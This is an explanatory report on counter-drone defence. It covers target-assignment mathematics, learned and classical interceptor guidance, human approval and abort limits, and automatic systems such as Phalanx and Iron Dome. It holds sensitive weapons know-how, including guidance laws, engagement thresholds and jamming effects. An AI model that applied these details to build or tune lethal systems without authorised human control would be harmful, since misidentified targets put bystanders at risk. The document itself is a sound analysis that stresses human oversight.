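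Simpler methods are still attractive because they are fast and easy to program. The maximum marginal return rule makes whichever single assignment prevents the most expected damage, then the next best, and so on. The result is often close to the best plan, but it can be far worse when effectors differ. Suppose a base has one interceptor drone, which stops any drone 80% of the time, and one jammer, which stops a radio-controlled drone 70% of the time but does nothing to a drone guided through an optical fibre. The radio-controlled drone threatens damage of 10 and the fibre-guided one 9. The rule first assigns the interceptor to the radio-controlled drone, because this prevents 8 of expected damage, more than any other single assignment. The jammer is then useful only against the same drone, so nothing stops the fibre-guided one and the total expected damage is 9.6. Jamming the radio-controlled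 drone and sending the interceptor at the other would have reduced it to 4.8.

Attacks unfold over time, which makes the problem harder. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish the static problem, in which all weapons engage in one stage, from the dynamic one, in which the defender fires, assesses the result and decides again. Assessing the result between shots saves interceptors. In the example with drones threatening 10 and 2, suppose the defender has time to send one interceptor at the first drone and see the result before sending the other. If the first interceptor succeeds, the second can go to the other drone. The expected loss falls from 2.9 to 1.92.

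But planning for every possible result takes a lot of computation. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defence that fires a fixed number of effectors each round and then learns which threats survived. A complete plan has to cover every possible set of survivors, and with 50 drones there are about 10¹⁵ such sets. Much simpler policies do well in this model. Spreading fire evenly over the survivors is the best possible policy when all threats are equally hard to stop, and also when the defence can fire only two effectors a round. If firepower grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, an even spread needs at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best policy to clear them.

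But their threats have no V, so with two effectors a round, their policy would send one interceptor at each of the two drones above, even when one threatens 10 and the other 2. The difference comes from the objective. Chen and colleagues recommend different rules for clearing the attack quickly, stopping every threat before a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. So whoever chooses the objective makes some of the tactical decisions in advance.

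The probabilities also change during the attack. Planners commonly assign interceptors to drones first and choose their flight paths afterwards, according to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes a language model for the dynamic problem. Separating these steps keeps the calculation manageable. But an interceptor's chance of success depends on its path, so an assignment that looked good at launch may be poor after the drone turns.

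Finally, a system may have no central computer to do the calculation. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for platforms that know only their own weapons and the targets they can see. Each platform bids for a target according to how much its weapon would reduce the expected loss. The platforms exchange bids with their neighbours until they agree, and they can accept several bids at once if the bids do not conflict. The method is designed to keep messages short and few, because an enemy can locate a platform from its radio emissions. The platforms share a list of target identifiers and values, so if a helicopter is listed by mistake, every platform in range may bid on it.

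### Rules, optimisation and learning

A fixed rule ranks drones by a formula that a person wrote, such as nearest first. Anyone, including an attacker, can read it and predict what it will do. Optimisation compares whole plans and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. It would have solved the jammer example, but it needs a reasonable value for every V and p.

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. If a gun takes a second to turn to a new target, the designer of a fixed rule or an optimiser has to include that delay in the calculation. A learning program can learn the delay's effect from thousands of simulated attacks in which slow turning let drones through. The trained rule is usually a neural network, and people cannot simply inspect it to see why it made a choice. Good results in training also do not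 guarantee that it will work well against a different kind of attack.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, compared a learned rule for choosing targets with a hand-written one. The simulated arena is 200 metres square and 50 metres high. Fifty explosive drones, with top speeds of 10, 20 or 30 metres per second, start along one edge and fly toward the opposite half, which contains three circular zones with values of 2, 5 and 10. A drone that hits a zone does damage equal to its explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. Four effectors stand in a line across the middle of the arena. Each turns at up to 90 degrees a second horizontally and 60 vertically, can fire only when locked on a drone, and takes half a second to recharge.

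At each step, the program receives:

- a noisy position for every drone, together with its recent positions
- whether each drone is still flying
- an estimate of each drone's explosive power, which is right only 40% of the time for a medium charge
- where each effector is pointing, whether it is locked on, and whether it is ready to fire

The program then picks one drone for each effector. The reward is zero when no drone gets through, and negative in proportion to the damage when a drone hits a zone. Palmas trained the program for 80 million steps. Preventing it from choosing drones that were already down made training about ten times as efficient.

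Palmas then ran 500 simulated attacks. The learned rule let through an average of 40.7% of the possible damage, compared with 52.1% for the hand-written rule, a reduction of about 22%. With the learned rule, the effectors were locked on a drone 67% of the time, up from 53%, and use of available weapons rose from 55% to 63%. Palmas notes that damage was only weakly correlated with these two measures, so the learned rule was probably also choosing better targets.

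It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning, because the hand-written rule appears to be poor. It divides each drone's distance to each of the three zones by that zone's value times its radius, adds up the results, and divides the total by the drone's explosive power. Inactive drones get an extra 1,000 points, so the lowest score must come first. But this formula gives the most weight to the zone with the smallest value and radius. A metre of distance to the zone worth 2 counts ten times as much as a metre to the zone worth 10. A drone directly above the least valuable zone therefore ranks ahead of an identical drone directly above the most valuable one. The formula also ignores where the effectors are pointing. If the code follows the printed formula, the learned rule beat a weak baseline. Palmas lists other rules, including one that minimises expected loss step by step,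 but reports results only for this rule, the learned one and random choice. An optimiser would have been a stronger comparison.

The attackers are also easier to learn against than real ones. Their paths vary from one attack to the next, but each path is fixed in advance, and no drone reacts to the defence. A real attacker who noticed that the defenders favoured certain drones as targets could send cheap ones that looked similar. The zones and effectors stay in the same places, and the learned rule does not take the zones' positions as input. Palmas writes that the rule adapts to new layouts without retraining, but these tests could not show that.

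The most important limitation for authorisation is that every object in the simulation is hostile. The program must choose a target drone for every effector at every step, with no option to hold fire. The reward also contains no penalty for a wrong engagement, so if a helicopter flew into the simulation, the only drawback to shooting it down would be lost time.

Palmas offers the program as decision support, with a person approving or changing its recommendations. But the 500 attacks involved no people, and the program's choices took effect immediately, so the 40.7% is a result for software acting alone. The drones start about 100 metres from the edge of the nearest zone, so the fastest could reach it in three to four seconds and the slowest in about ten. A defence that waited for a person to approve each recommendation would probably allow more damage.

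### The missing term

Identification and defeat belong to the same problem, and NATO's *Detection, Tracking, ID and Defeat of Small UAVs in Complex Environments*, a research symposium in Copenhagen in October 2023, brought them together under one title. In the assignment models above, however, identification is complete before the calculation begins. Putting the uncertainty back requires one more comparison. An engagement is worthwhile only if:

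h × B > (1 − h) × H

Here h is the probability that the track is hostile, B is the damage the engagement would prevent if it is, and H is the harm the engagement would do if it is not. For a single effector, B is V × p. Debris may also injure people when the target is hostile, and a careful planner would subtract that harm from B. Rearranged, the rule is to engage only when h is greater than H / (H + B).

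Suppose a hostile drone threatens damage of 10 and an interceptor stops it 70% of the time, so B is 7. At the city site in the earlier illustration, a flagged track had a 17% chance of being hostile, so engaging it would make sense only if the harm of a mistake were below about 1.4. On the battlefield, where the chance was 95% even with friendly drones in the air, the limit would be 133. The same interceptor and threat can therefore justify engaging on the battlefield but not in the city.

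In a full assignment problem, the quantity to minimise becomes:

Σⱼ [ hⱼ × Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ + (1 − hⱼ) × Hⱼ ]

Hⱼ depends on which effectors the defender uses against track *j*, and is zero if it uses none.

A simpler change, multiplying each V by the probability that the track is hostile, leaves out the harm of attacking a harmless drone. Suppose one drone is certainly hostile and threatens damage of 10. A second track would threaten 4 if hostile but has a 50% chance of being a hobbyist's drone, so the designer enters it as 2. With two interceptors, the formula assigns both to the first drone. A third would prevent only 0.63 of expected damage there but 1.4 at the second track, so the formula assigns it to the second track. In the standard problem an extra shot never increases the expected loss, so leaving a weapon unused never reduces it. But if wrongly attacking the hobbyist's drone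 does harm of 20, the expected harm is 10, which exceeds the 1.4 prevented, and the third interceptor should go to the first drone or stay on the ground.

Recent models lack this term. Mammadov and colleagues include a cost for each weapon used, which can stop the software wasting an expensive missile on a cheap drone. The cost depends on the weapon and not on its target, so a shot at an airliner costs the same as a shot at an attacker. Their model minimises only surviving target value and weapon costs, neither of which measures harm to bystanders, although they write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the defence must use its full capacity every round while any threat remains, so it too cannot hold fire.

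### Watching, warning and choosing a gentler effector

The engage-or-hold rule becomes more useful when a defender uses it to compare several responses. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a hostile drone would do damage of 10. The last column gives the response with the highest expected benefit.

| Response | Damage prevented if hostile | Harm if not hostile | Better than doing nothing above | Best response when the chance of hostility is |
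|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 0 | n/a | Below 5% |
| Warn the pilot or send a patrol | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% to 24% |
| Jammer | 4 | 1 | 20% | 24% to 80% |
| Interceptor with a net | 5 | 5 | 50% | 80% to 88% |
| Interceptor with an explosive charge | 7 | 20 | 74% | Above 88% |

The explosive interceptor passes the basic test at 74%, but the jammer or the net has a higher expected benefit up to 88%. Software that applied the rule only to its most powerful weapon would therefore use it too soon. At 17%, the best response is to warn the pilot or send a patrol, which fits the JIATF-401 handbook's preference for trying cheaper measures before shooting.

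The thresholds depend on the drone and the place. A jammer is useless against a drone with no radio link, so the defender should then switch from a warning to a net at about 55%. The explosive interceptor's threshold also rises with the number of people under the drone's path, which the software would have to estimate.

The table also understates the value of watching, because it leaves out what the defender might learn. Suppose the explosive interceptor is the only weapon available, and that a closer look with a camera would show for certain whether the object is hostile but reduce the interceptor's chance of success from 70% to 60%. If the chance of hostility is 50%, the expected value is −6.5 for firing now, zero for doing nothing and 3 for looking first. Looking first remains the best choice until the chance of hostility reaches about 95%. A real camera may not give a certain answer,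 and a drone ten seconds from its target may leave no time for a look. But this reason to delay doesn't depend on how slowly people decide, so a fully automatic system should often wait too.

All of this depends on h, which a classifier's confidence may not estimate reliably. Some neural networks also produce a measure of how little evidence they have, called vacuity, which operators could in principle use to identify doubtful classifications. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) finds that among confident detections, where such a warning would matter most, vacuity ranked errors no better than the ordinary detection score did. Vacuity looks useful when averaged over all detections only because many errors have low scores and are easy to spot. A system might therefore give a hostile drone and a friendly one the same 95% score, and vacuity would not help an operator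 tell them apart.

Data can improve estimates of h and p, but V and H are judgements about what is worth protecting and whom the defence may put at risk. Under pre-authorised engagement, an officer makes those judgements before any drone appears. Under per-target approval, the officer can revise them after seeing the drone's track, for example if a school bus has stopped below it.

Few people would accept any finite number for H for some objects, such as airliners, so a designer can use a fixed limit instead. Ahuja and colleagues say their algorithms can handle an upper limit on the number of weapons assigned to a target. If the limit for each track is zero until a person approves the engagement, the same software needs approval for each target. It can still calculate which effector it would use, so a recommendation is ready when the person decides.

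### Teams of drones that switch tactics

When the defence uses interceptor drones, software can also give each one a different job and change it during the attack. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) simulates a team of interceptors that can defend the perimeter, scout, capture an intruder or neutralise it. In each planning cycle, a large language model assigns the roles and gives a one-sentence reason for each. Separate software then flies the drones.

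Defenders use the same pursuit method whether they are capturing or neutralising an intruder. To neutralise it, a defender collides with it, and both aircraft are lost. To capture it, at least two defenders must come close at the same time without touching it, which takes longer but preserves all the aircraft. Acharya and colleagues prefer capture when it is feasible because investigators can examine the captured drone, and they also mention the risk of aggressive interception near sensitive places. The engage-or-hold rule provides another reason to prefer capture, since a permitted drone captured by mistake can go back to its owner.

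Acharya and colleagues describe the choice between these roles as a choice of rules of engagement, which the language model makes again in each cycle. In armed forces, commanders issue such rules and soldiers follow them. Permission to stop a drone would therefore not determine whether the team captures it or rams it, and that choice could change during the pursuit. A commander could require separate approval before any defender neutralises an intruder.

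*Consensus Within, Competition Between*, by some of the same researchers, compares three ways to organise a similar team. Four defenders protect a region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. In the first team, a single language model assigns every task. In the second, each defender has its own model and bids for tasks in an auction. In the third, each defender takes the task it scores highest, so two may chase the same intruder. When no defender sent false reports, intruders got through in 15% of runs against the auction team, 32% against the team with a single model and 29% against the third team.

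In the standard version of the auction team, the model could adjust bids only by choosing among options researchers had written in advance. When they let a low-cost model set the weights itself and drop intruders altogether, intruders got through 38 percentage points more often. A stronger model with the same freedom did about as well as the low-cost model restricted to the prewritten options. This result comes from one simplified game, but it gives a practical reason, apart from any legal or moral one, to limit software to a list of approved tactics.

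The researchers then added birds and civilian drones, and gave the models a picture of each object. Over five runs, each team using the low-cost model lost three to five defenders in collisions with harmless objects. Teams using the stronger model lost none. Five runs are too few to show that such collisions are rare, because even a team that had them in 45% of runs would complete five runs without a collision about one time in 20.

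In the game, the only penalty for these mistakes is losing the defender. Hitting a civilian drone carries the same penalty as hitting a bird, and the damage to the drone's owner does not count. The penalty is still more than Palmas's program had to consider, and it trains a team to be suitably careful when interceptors are scarce. A team with plenty of interceptors would have less reason to be careful, although the harm to other people would be the same.

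Intruders disguised as birds caused the opposite mistake. The stronger model dropped them from pursuit in 59% to 61% of its decisions, compared with 1% to 16% without the disguise. Adding a one-sentence warning about disguised intruders to its instructions reduced the rate to between 0% and 25%. Such a warning effectively raises the model's estimate of how likely any bird is to be hostile, so defenders who use one should check whether the team also starts chasing real birds.

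The simulation also gives the models time that a real defence would not have. A call to the language model took a median of two seconds, but the researchers paused the game during each call and counted it as only a tenth of a second. Simple rules and small trained networks can choose much faster, so a defence might use a language model to set roles and priorities before an attack and a faster program to choose each target during it.

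## How does an interceptor drone pursue its target without a pilot?

An interceptor drone usually flies to its target in two phases. During midcourse guidance, it heads for a position reported by a ground radar. During terminal guidance, it steers by its own sensors, often a cheap camera fixed in the nose. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) write in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* that people still fly most interceptors by hand in the terminal phase. With funding from Delft University of Technology and the company Dremian, they put a neural network in control instead and flew it against a real aircraft.

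### From the radar to the camera

A ground radar can typically guide an interceptor to within a few hundred metres of its target, but terminal guidance has to be accurate to about a metre. The interceptor's camera must find the target in between. The camera used by van Hamersveld and colleagues covers 60 degrees, or 30 degrees on each side of the nose. If the radar position is wrong by 300 metres to one side, a target 500 metres ahead is 31 degrees off the nose, just outside the picture. At 1,000 metres the target is well inside the picture, but a drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan is only about two pixels wide, compared with about 19 pixels at 100 metres. An interceptor may therefore have to search for its target after the radar has guided it to the area.

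In the study's flights, a pilot aimed the interceptor at the target, waited for a detection to appear on the camera feed, and then switched the network on. The network cannot start without a detection, and the researchers leave radar-assisted automatic acquisition to future work.

After the hand-over, a program called a Kalman filter turns the separate detections into a continuous track. Between detections, it predicts where the target should be from the target's estimated position, speed and acceleration, and it corrects the prediction whenever the camera detects the target again.

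### Steering at the target, or ahead of it

A guidance law is a rule that converts the target's direction into steering commands. The simplest is pure pursuit, in which the interceptor always steers at the target's present position. Proportional navigation, long used in missiles, responds instead to the rotation of the line of sight, the imaginary line from the interceptor to the target. *Acceleration-Based Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs for Guidance Applications* (2026) gives it in this form:

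a = N × V × ω

- a is the sideways acceleration that the interceptor should produce.
- N is a constant that the designer chooses, often about 3.
- V is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance to the target shrinks.
- ω is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, in radians per second.

Suppose a drone is 400 metres due north of the interceptor and flying east at 15 metres per second, while the interceptor flies at 25. Under pure pursuit, the interceptor always heads straight for the drone, so it sets off north and bends gradually east. It ends up behind the drone and catches it after 25 seconds. If it instead heads 37 degrees east of north from the start, it matches the drone's eastward motion and meets it after 20 seconds. On that course the drone stays due north of the interceptor and gets steadily nearer, which is also how sailors recognise a collision course.

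Proportional navigation steers toward such a course without calculating the meeting point. If the interceptor starts out due north, the line of sight begins to rotate at about 2 degrees per second, and with N at 3 the formula gives a sideways acceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared. As the interceptor turns east, the rotation slows, and the interceptor stops turning when the line of sight no longer rotates. This can be very precise against a stationary target. *Acceleration-Based Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs for Guidance Applications* reports a flight in which a fixed-wing drone passed 0.58 metres from a virtual point that had been 600 metres away.

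A drone that turns late is much harder to hit. If the same sideways mismatch of 15 metres per second appears when the drone is 40 metres away, the line of sight rotates ten times as fast. Under the formula, the interceptor must then accelerate at 28 metres per second squared, nearly three times the acceleration of gravity, and it will miss if it cannot turn that hard. Pure pursuit also requires tight turns close to a crossing target, and it tends to end in a chase from behind, in which the interceptor can catch the target only if it is faster.

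The interceptor's camera can also lose sight of the target. On the collision course in the example, the target is 37 degrees off the interceptor's nose, so a fixed camera covering 30 degrees on each side cannot detect it. Missiles avoid this with a seeker that swivels to follow the target. Proportional navigation also needs the rate at which the bearing changes, and small errors in each bearing produce large errors in that rate. Pure pursuit needs only the bearing and keeps the target near the middle of the picture. But neither law can steer for long without new detections. *BeeHive* (Haldrup, 2026), a master's thesis on a low-cost interceptor, allows at most one second without contact, because a target flying at 15 metres per second has then moved 15 metres and probably left the picture.

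### Training a network to fly the approach

Van Hamersveld and colleagues replaced the guidance law and the autopilot with a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning. The network receives the filter's estimate of the target's relative position and velocity, a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, the time since the last detection, and the interceptor's own motion. It uses these to set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second. Training rewarded the network for getting closer, intercepting early and keeping the target in view, and penalised it for losing the target, moving abruptly and flying close to a stall.

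The network trained in ten stages because the whole task was too hard to learn at once. At first the target was near and almost stationary. Later stages added faster and manoeuvring targets, wind, longer gaps in detection, processing delays, and random changes to the interceptor's flight characteristics, which kept the network from relying on one exact model of the aircraft. The network moved up a stage whenever it intercepted 75% of its targets, but it never got past the ninth.

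The researchers trained more than 120 networks and report only the one that succeeded in flight. After the flights, they found an error in the training simulation that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. They corrected the error before comparing the network with the classical laws, but did not retrain the network.

That comparison took place entirely in simulation. All three controllers used the same camera model and filter, and the network did best overall. Part of its advantage came from coping with a poor camera. When the researchers gave the classical laws an ideal camera that covered 180 degrees and never missed the target, pure pursuit matched the network, which still had the ordinary camera, in the hardest stages, and proportional navigation slightly beat it. The network also improved when it had the ideal camera.

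The ranking also depended on what the target did. Against a strongly manoeuvring target, the network intercepted 78% of the time, pure pursuit 62% and proportional navigation 54%. Against a target flying straight at 20 metres per second, faster than those in the network's training, the network's success rate was 70% and pure pursuit's was 92%. The direction of approach mattered even more. The network succeeded in 83% of approaches from behind, but only 58% head-on and 47% at 45 degrees, where proportional navigation did better. Wind of 9 metres per second hardly affected the network or pure pursuit, but it reduced proportional navigation's success rate to 73% in one passage of the paper and below 60% in another.

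The classical laws might perform better if implemented differently. The researchers tuned the underlying autopilot by hand, and they replaced the closing speed in the formula with the interceptor's own speed because their camera could not measure closing speed reliably. They did not flight-test either law.

### The flights

The researchers began with virtual targets, which software drew into the camera data at chosen coordinates. This let them test the steering separately from the detector.

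| Target | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | On video, the interceptor passed through the target 5 times |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 passes within 3 metres, 2 misses, 2 attempts stopped after the interceptor steered away |
| Real fixed-wing drone, with a pilot adding evasive turns | 6 | 3 counted as interceptions |

It is uncertain whether all three interceptions of the real drone met the study's definition, which was coming within 3 metres of the target. The pilots took over at the end to prevent a collision, and the target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch. From the video, the researchers estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, while the interceptor's own filter gave 3, 4 and 6. The true distances were probably smaller in two of the cases, because the interceptor passed underneath the target after the last usable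 image. The flights show that the network could chase a real, turning aircraft to within several metres, but not how often it would have come within 3.

The paper also presents its targets as stand-ins for much larger drones. The real target had a wingspan of about 1.7 metres and flew at roughly 15 metres per second. Shahed-type attack drones can exceed 250 kilometres per hour (about 70 metres per second). This interceptor's top speed is about 40 metres per second, so it could not catch one from behind, the approach the network handles best.

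*Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a steering rule with no learned component. Like skilled drone pilots, the interceptor keeps its target centred from left to right but lets it drift up and down in the picture, which leaves more freedom to accelerate. The interceptor, a quadcopter with a small wing, chased a balloon hanging from another drone in gusty wind. It hit the balloon in 9 of 10 trials when the towing drone hovered, and in 16 of 21 when the towing drone flew evasively at 6 to 8 metres per second (the text says 71%, but the listed trials come to 76%). In the evasive trials, success fell from 7 of 8 at starting distances of 30 to 50 metres to 3 of 5 beyond 70 metres. At 30 to 70 metres, the new method succeeded in 13 of 16 trials, compared with 6 of 16 for an earlier method by some of the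 same researchers. Much of the researchers' work went into correcting for the delay between taking a picture and using it. With a delay of about 0.15 seconds, a target moving at 8 metres per second is already 1.2 metres from where the picture shows it.

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pursuer carrying a net and an evader against each other. In the larger of two simulated arenas, the trained pursuer caught 67% of the trained evaders, compared with 49% for a variant of proportional navigation and 25% for pure pursuit. But it caught only 21% of hovering drones, mostly because it ran out of time, while pure pursuit caught all of them. Its opponent in training had always tried to escape, so it had little practice with a stationary one. A drone hovering to film a base would be an ordinary target, and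 testing only against evasive drones would have missed this failure. The comparison also somewhat favours the trained pursuer, because the classical methods ignored the arena's edges and often failed by crashing or flying out. In the one real flight, the pursuer caught a simulated drone seven times in 28 seconds, indoors, with a motion-capture system measuring the pursuer's position.

Other recent work tests easier cases. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) trains a quadcopter in simulation against an intruder that flies at constant speed and always stays in the camera's view. *ISB-NMPC* (2026) reports real flights guided only by camera bearings, against one nearly stationary target and another moving at about 5 metres per second. None of these results gives a success rate against a fast drone whose operator is trying to evade interception.

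### What a person can still approve

At 50 commands a second, a six-second approach involves 300 steering commands, too many for a person to approve one by one. This is true whether the interceptor uses a learned network or proportional navigation. But engineers can work out the path a guidance law will produce by reading it, whereas they can only find out how the network behaves by testing it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues noticed that their network kept swinging the rudder from side to side, more strongly when it estimated that the target was farther away. They checked whether this helped to measure distance, find a lost target or slow the aircraft down, and found no support for any of these explanations.

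A person can approve the conditions under which the steering takes place:

- **The target:** the object that the interceptor may attack.
- **The area:** the airspace in which it may fly and make contact. This network receives no map and no position over the ground, so separate software would have to take control at the boundary.
- **The point of no return:** the distance or time before impact after which nobody can call the interceptor back.

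The approval should also state whether it covers a second attempt. In training, each simulated engagement ended when the interceptor reached the target. In real flight, the engagement continued past that point, and the interceptor turned sharply after passing a stationary virtual target to find it again. An officer who approved one pass might not want another over a different part of the town.

### When the camera locks onto something else

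In one flight against the real drone, the detector picked up a bird or another aircraft. The operators saw the detection on the camera feed, took it for the target and switched the network on. The detection soon faded, but the interceptor kept flying toward the position predicted by the filter. Six seconds into the engagement, it was still flying after 3.7 seconds without a detection. The researchers count this persistence as a strength, since a real target may come back into view. But it is a serious weakness for authorisation, because the operators had approved the wrong object and the interceptor continued the engagement after losing the detection.

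In another flight, the estimated distance to the target started at 12 metres, rose to 54 and then fell to 4, and the detector lost contact for at least 1.7 seconds. The researchers suspect that the detector followed one or more illusory targets before it found the real drone. They counted the flight as an interception.

Several features of the system make such mistakes likely. The simulated camera produced noise and gaps but never a false target, so the network never trained with one. The detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the filter accepts everything above 0.3 and then discards the score. To calculate distance, the filter also assumes that every detected object is 1.7 metres wide, like the expected drone. It would therefore place an airliner with a 34-metre wingspan at 100 metres when it was two kilometres away. The detector had particular trouble when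 the interceptor was behind the target, because the target's profile was thin and the background cluttered, although the network steers best from there.

The hand-over can also cause an error. An officer may approve a track from a ground radar, but the interceptor's camera starts its own track, and a person or a program has to confirm that both tracks follow the same object. If the radar can be wrong by 300 metres, any drone within 300 metres of the reported position might be the approved target. The steering network receives positions and speeds but not the target's identity, so the interceptor flies just as smoothly after the wrong object, with no sign of the mistake.

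If the officer approved the object in the interceptor's own picture, the approval would apply to what the camera is following. This would not have prevented the mistake with the bird or aircraft, since the operators were looking at that picture. Software could also withdraw the approval when the apparent distance jumps or when contact is lost for too long. A three-second limit on lost contact would have stopped the chase after the wrong object and allowed the interception with the 1.7-second gap. But two flights are far too few to set the limit, and a shorter one would make the interceptor abandon more real targets. Van Hamersveld and colleagues suggest combining radar estimates with the camera's detections to make guidance more robust. This could also reveal when the interceptor has switched to an object far from the radar track, but not when it has switched between two drones flying close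 together.

### Calling an interceptor back

An abort needs a working link to the interceptor, enough time for it to turn away, and somewhere safe for it to come down. The flights show that aborts can work in good conditions. Each time the interceptor closed in on the real drone, the pilots took control and avoided a collision. But they were watching from the ground, expected the approach, and steered both aircraft. The operator of a hostile drone would not help avoid a collision, and the pilot of a helicopter attacked by mistake might not know that an interceptor was approaching.

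If a person needs one second to react, the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the interceptor takes 0.8 seconds to move five metres aside, the point of no return is two seconds before impact. In a chase from behind at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the interceptor is then 40 metres from the target. If it is flying at 40 metres per second and meets a 70-metre-per-second drone head-on, the distance is 220 metres. At that range, a drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan would be about 13 pixels wide in the camera from the study, so an operator might not see a mistake until it is too late to abort. If the interceptor carries an explosive charge, it must miss by more, so the point of no return comes earlier.

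The link may fail before then. Haldrup repeats an estimate that 40 to 60% of radio-controlled first-person-view drones lost control in areas of heavy jamming in 2025, and reports that some interceptors can complete an attack without a link once they have locked on. The designer has to decide in advance what the interceptor does if it loses the link. If it breaks off, an attacker can protect a drone by jamming the defenders, but if it continues, nobody can stop it. Continuing under veto control would let a jammer remove the veto while the permission stayed in force, so the engagement would become pre-authorised whether or not a commander had agreed to that.

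After a successful abort, the interceptor is still in the air, possibly with a live charge and little battery left. Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew at an airfield, where a pilot could take over manually. Over a city, a commander would have to choose open ground or water for it to come down on before launch, and the interceptor would need enough power to get there. Even without explosives, a 2.9-kilogram aircraft travelling at 25 metres per second could badly injure someone. The drone it was chasing is also still flying, and if it turns out to be hostile, the defenders need time to use another effector.

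## What do today's systems decide for themselves?

A gun that went into production for the US Navy in 1978 can find a target, judge it a threat and fire without a person's approval. Counter-drone systems are now said to do similar things, but the evidence varies widely. A capability is described here as demonstrated if it worked in a recorded engagement or in front of outside observers, officially stated if the evidence is the word of a government or an armed force, and advertised if the evidence comes from the system's maker or seller.

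### Phalanx

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists search, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and cease-fire among the jobs it combines. In manual mode, the software identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires, which makes this per-target approval. In automatic mode, the software picks the target, fires and decides when to stop. This is pre-authorised engagement, because the crew gives its permission by switching the mode on.

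The Navy's reason for the automatic mode is speed. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes a last line of defence built to respond faster than people can react. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, while a small drone at 45 miles per hour takes about 50 seconds.

Leaving the Phalanx gun in manual mode can be dangerous. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, whose captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic. But the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* quotes anonymous officials who said the gun was not in full working order and should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, so it is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship.

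The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a different failure of automatic mode, on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The crew of the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke from a fire ashore and warned nearby ships that an Iraqi missile was probably on its way. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, which fell between the Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already set to engage automatically, locked onto the chaff and fired, and some of its shells hit the Missouri.

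The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. People mistook it for a threat and launched chaff, which the machine then wrongly identified as a target. Nobody had to look at the target before the gun fired.

Navies accept this risk because the gun has a short range and the missiles it is meant to stop arrive very fast. A crew also has considerable control over the area around its ship. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at nearly the speed of sound, so an object that does is likely to be hostile. Two of these conditions had failed when the Jarrett's gun fired. A friendly ship was in the line of fire, and friendly forces had filled the air with false targets.

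### Iron Dome

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, also automates the choice of which objects are worth engaging. Its software estimates where each rocket will land. According to Janes' *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*, the system launches interceptors only at rockets heading for areas Israel has designated for protection. People make part of that decision in advance by drawing the protected areas, much as they set the value of a hangar in an assignment problem.

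This works well for rockets because an unguided rocket follows a predictable arc. A drone can cross an empty field and then turn toward a fuel store, so its current heading is much weaker evidence of where it will end up. The arc also helps distinguish a rocket from an airliner, although mistakes are still possible.

In March 2018, Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire from Gaza for rockets. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports ten interceptor launches, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (The Times of Israel) reports about 20, at roughly $50,000 each. Sirens sent thousands of people into shelters. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, Israel's air defence commander, said there had been no human or technical error, because the army had deliberately set the system to be very sensitive.

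The accounts are less clear about who permitted the launches. Haimovich told reporters that "we had five seconds to decide", according to Asymmetric Dialogue's *Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* (2018), a blog post. The Jewish Press also describes operators firing the interceptors. Both suggest that a person took part, but neither shows whether that person approved each launch, approved the whole salvo or merely let it proceed.

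If an operator did approve the launches, the sensitivity setting had already shaped the decision. The software labelled the objects as rockets heading for an Israeli community, and the operator had five seconds to find a reason to doubt that label. Whoever chose the setting had more time, but could not know which objects the software would mislabel.

Longer-range defences have a worse record in shared airspace. Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003. A counter-drone system at a city site also has to operate near harmless aircraft, though its effectors usually have a much shorter range.

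### Bumblebee V2

An interceptor drone can leave the small area around its launcher. Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V2, a quadcopter that rams other drones, can fly for up to an hour on one battery, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS* (2026). JIATF-401 is considering using it to defend bases in the United States.

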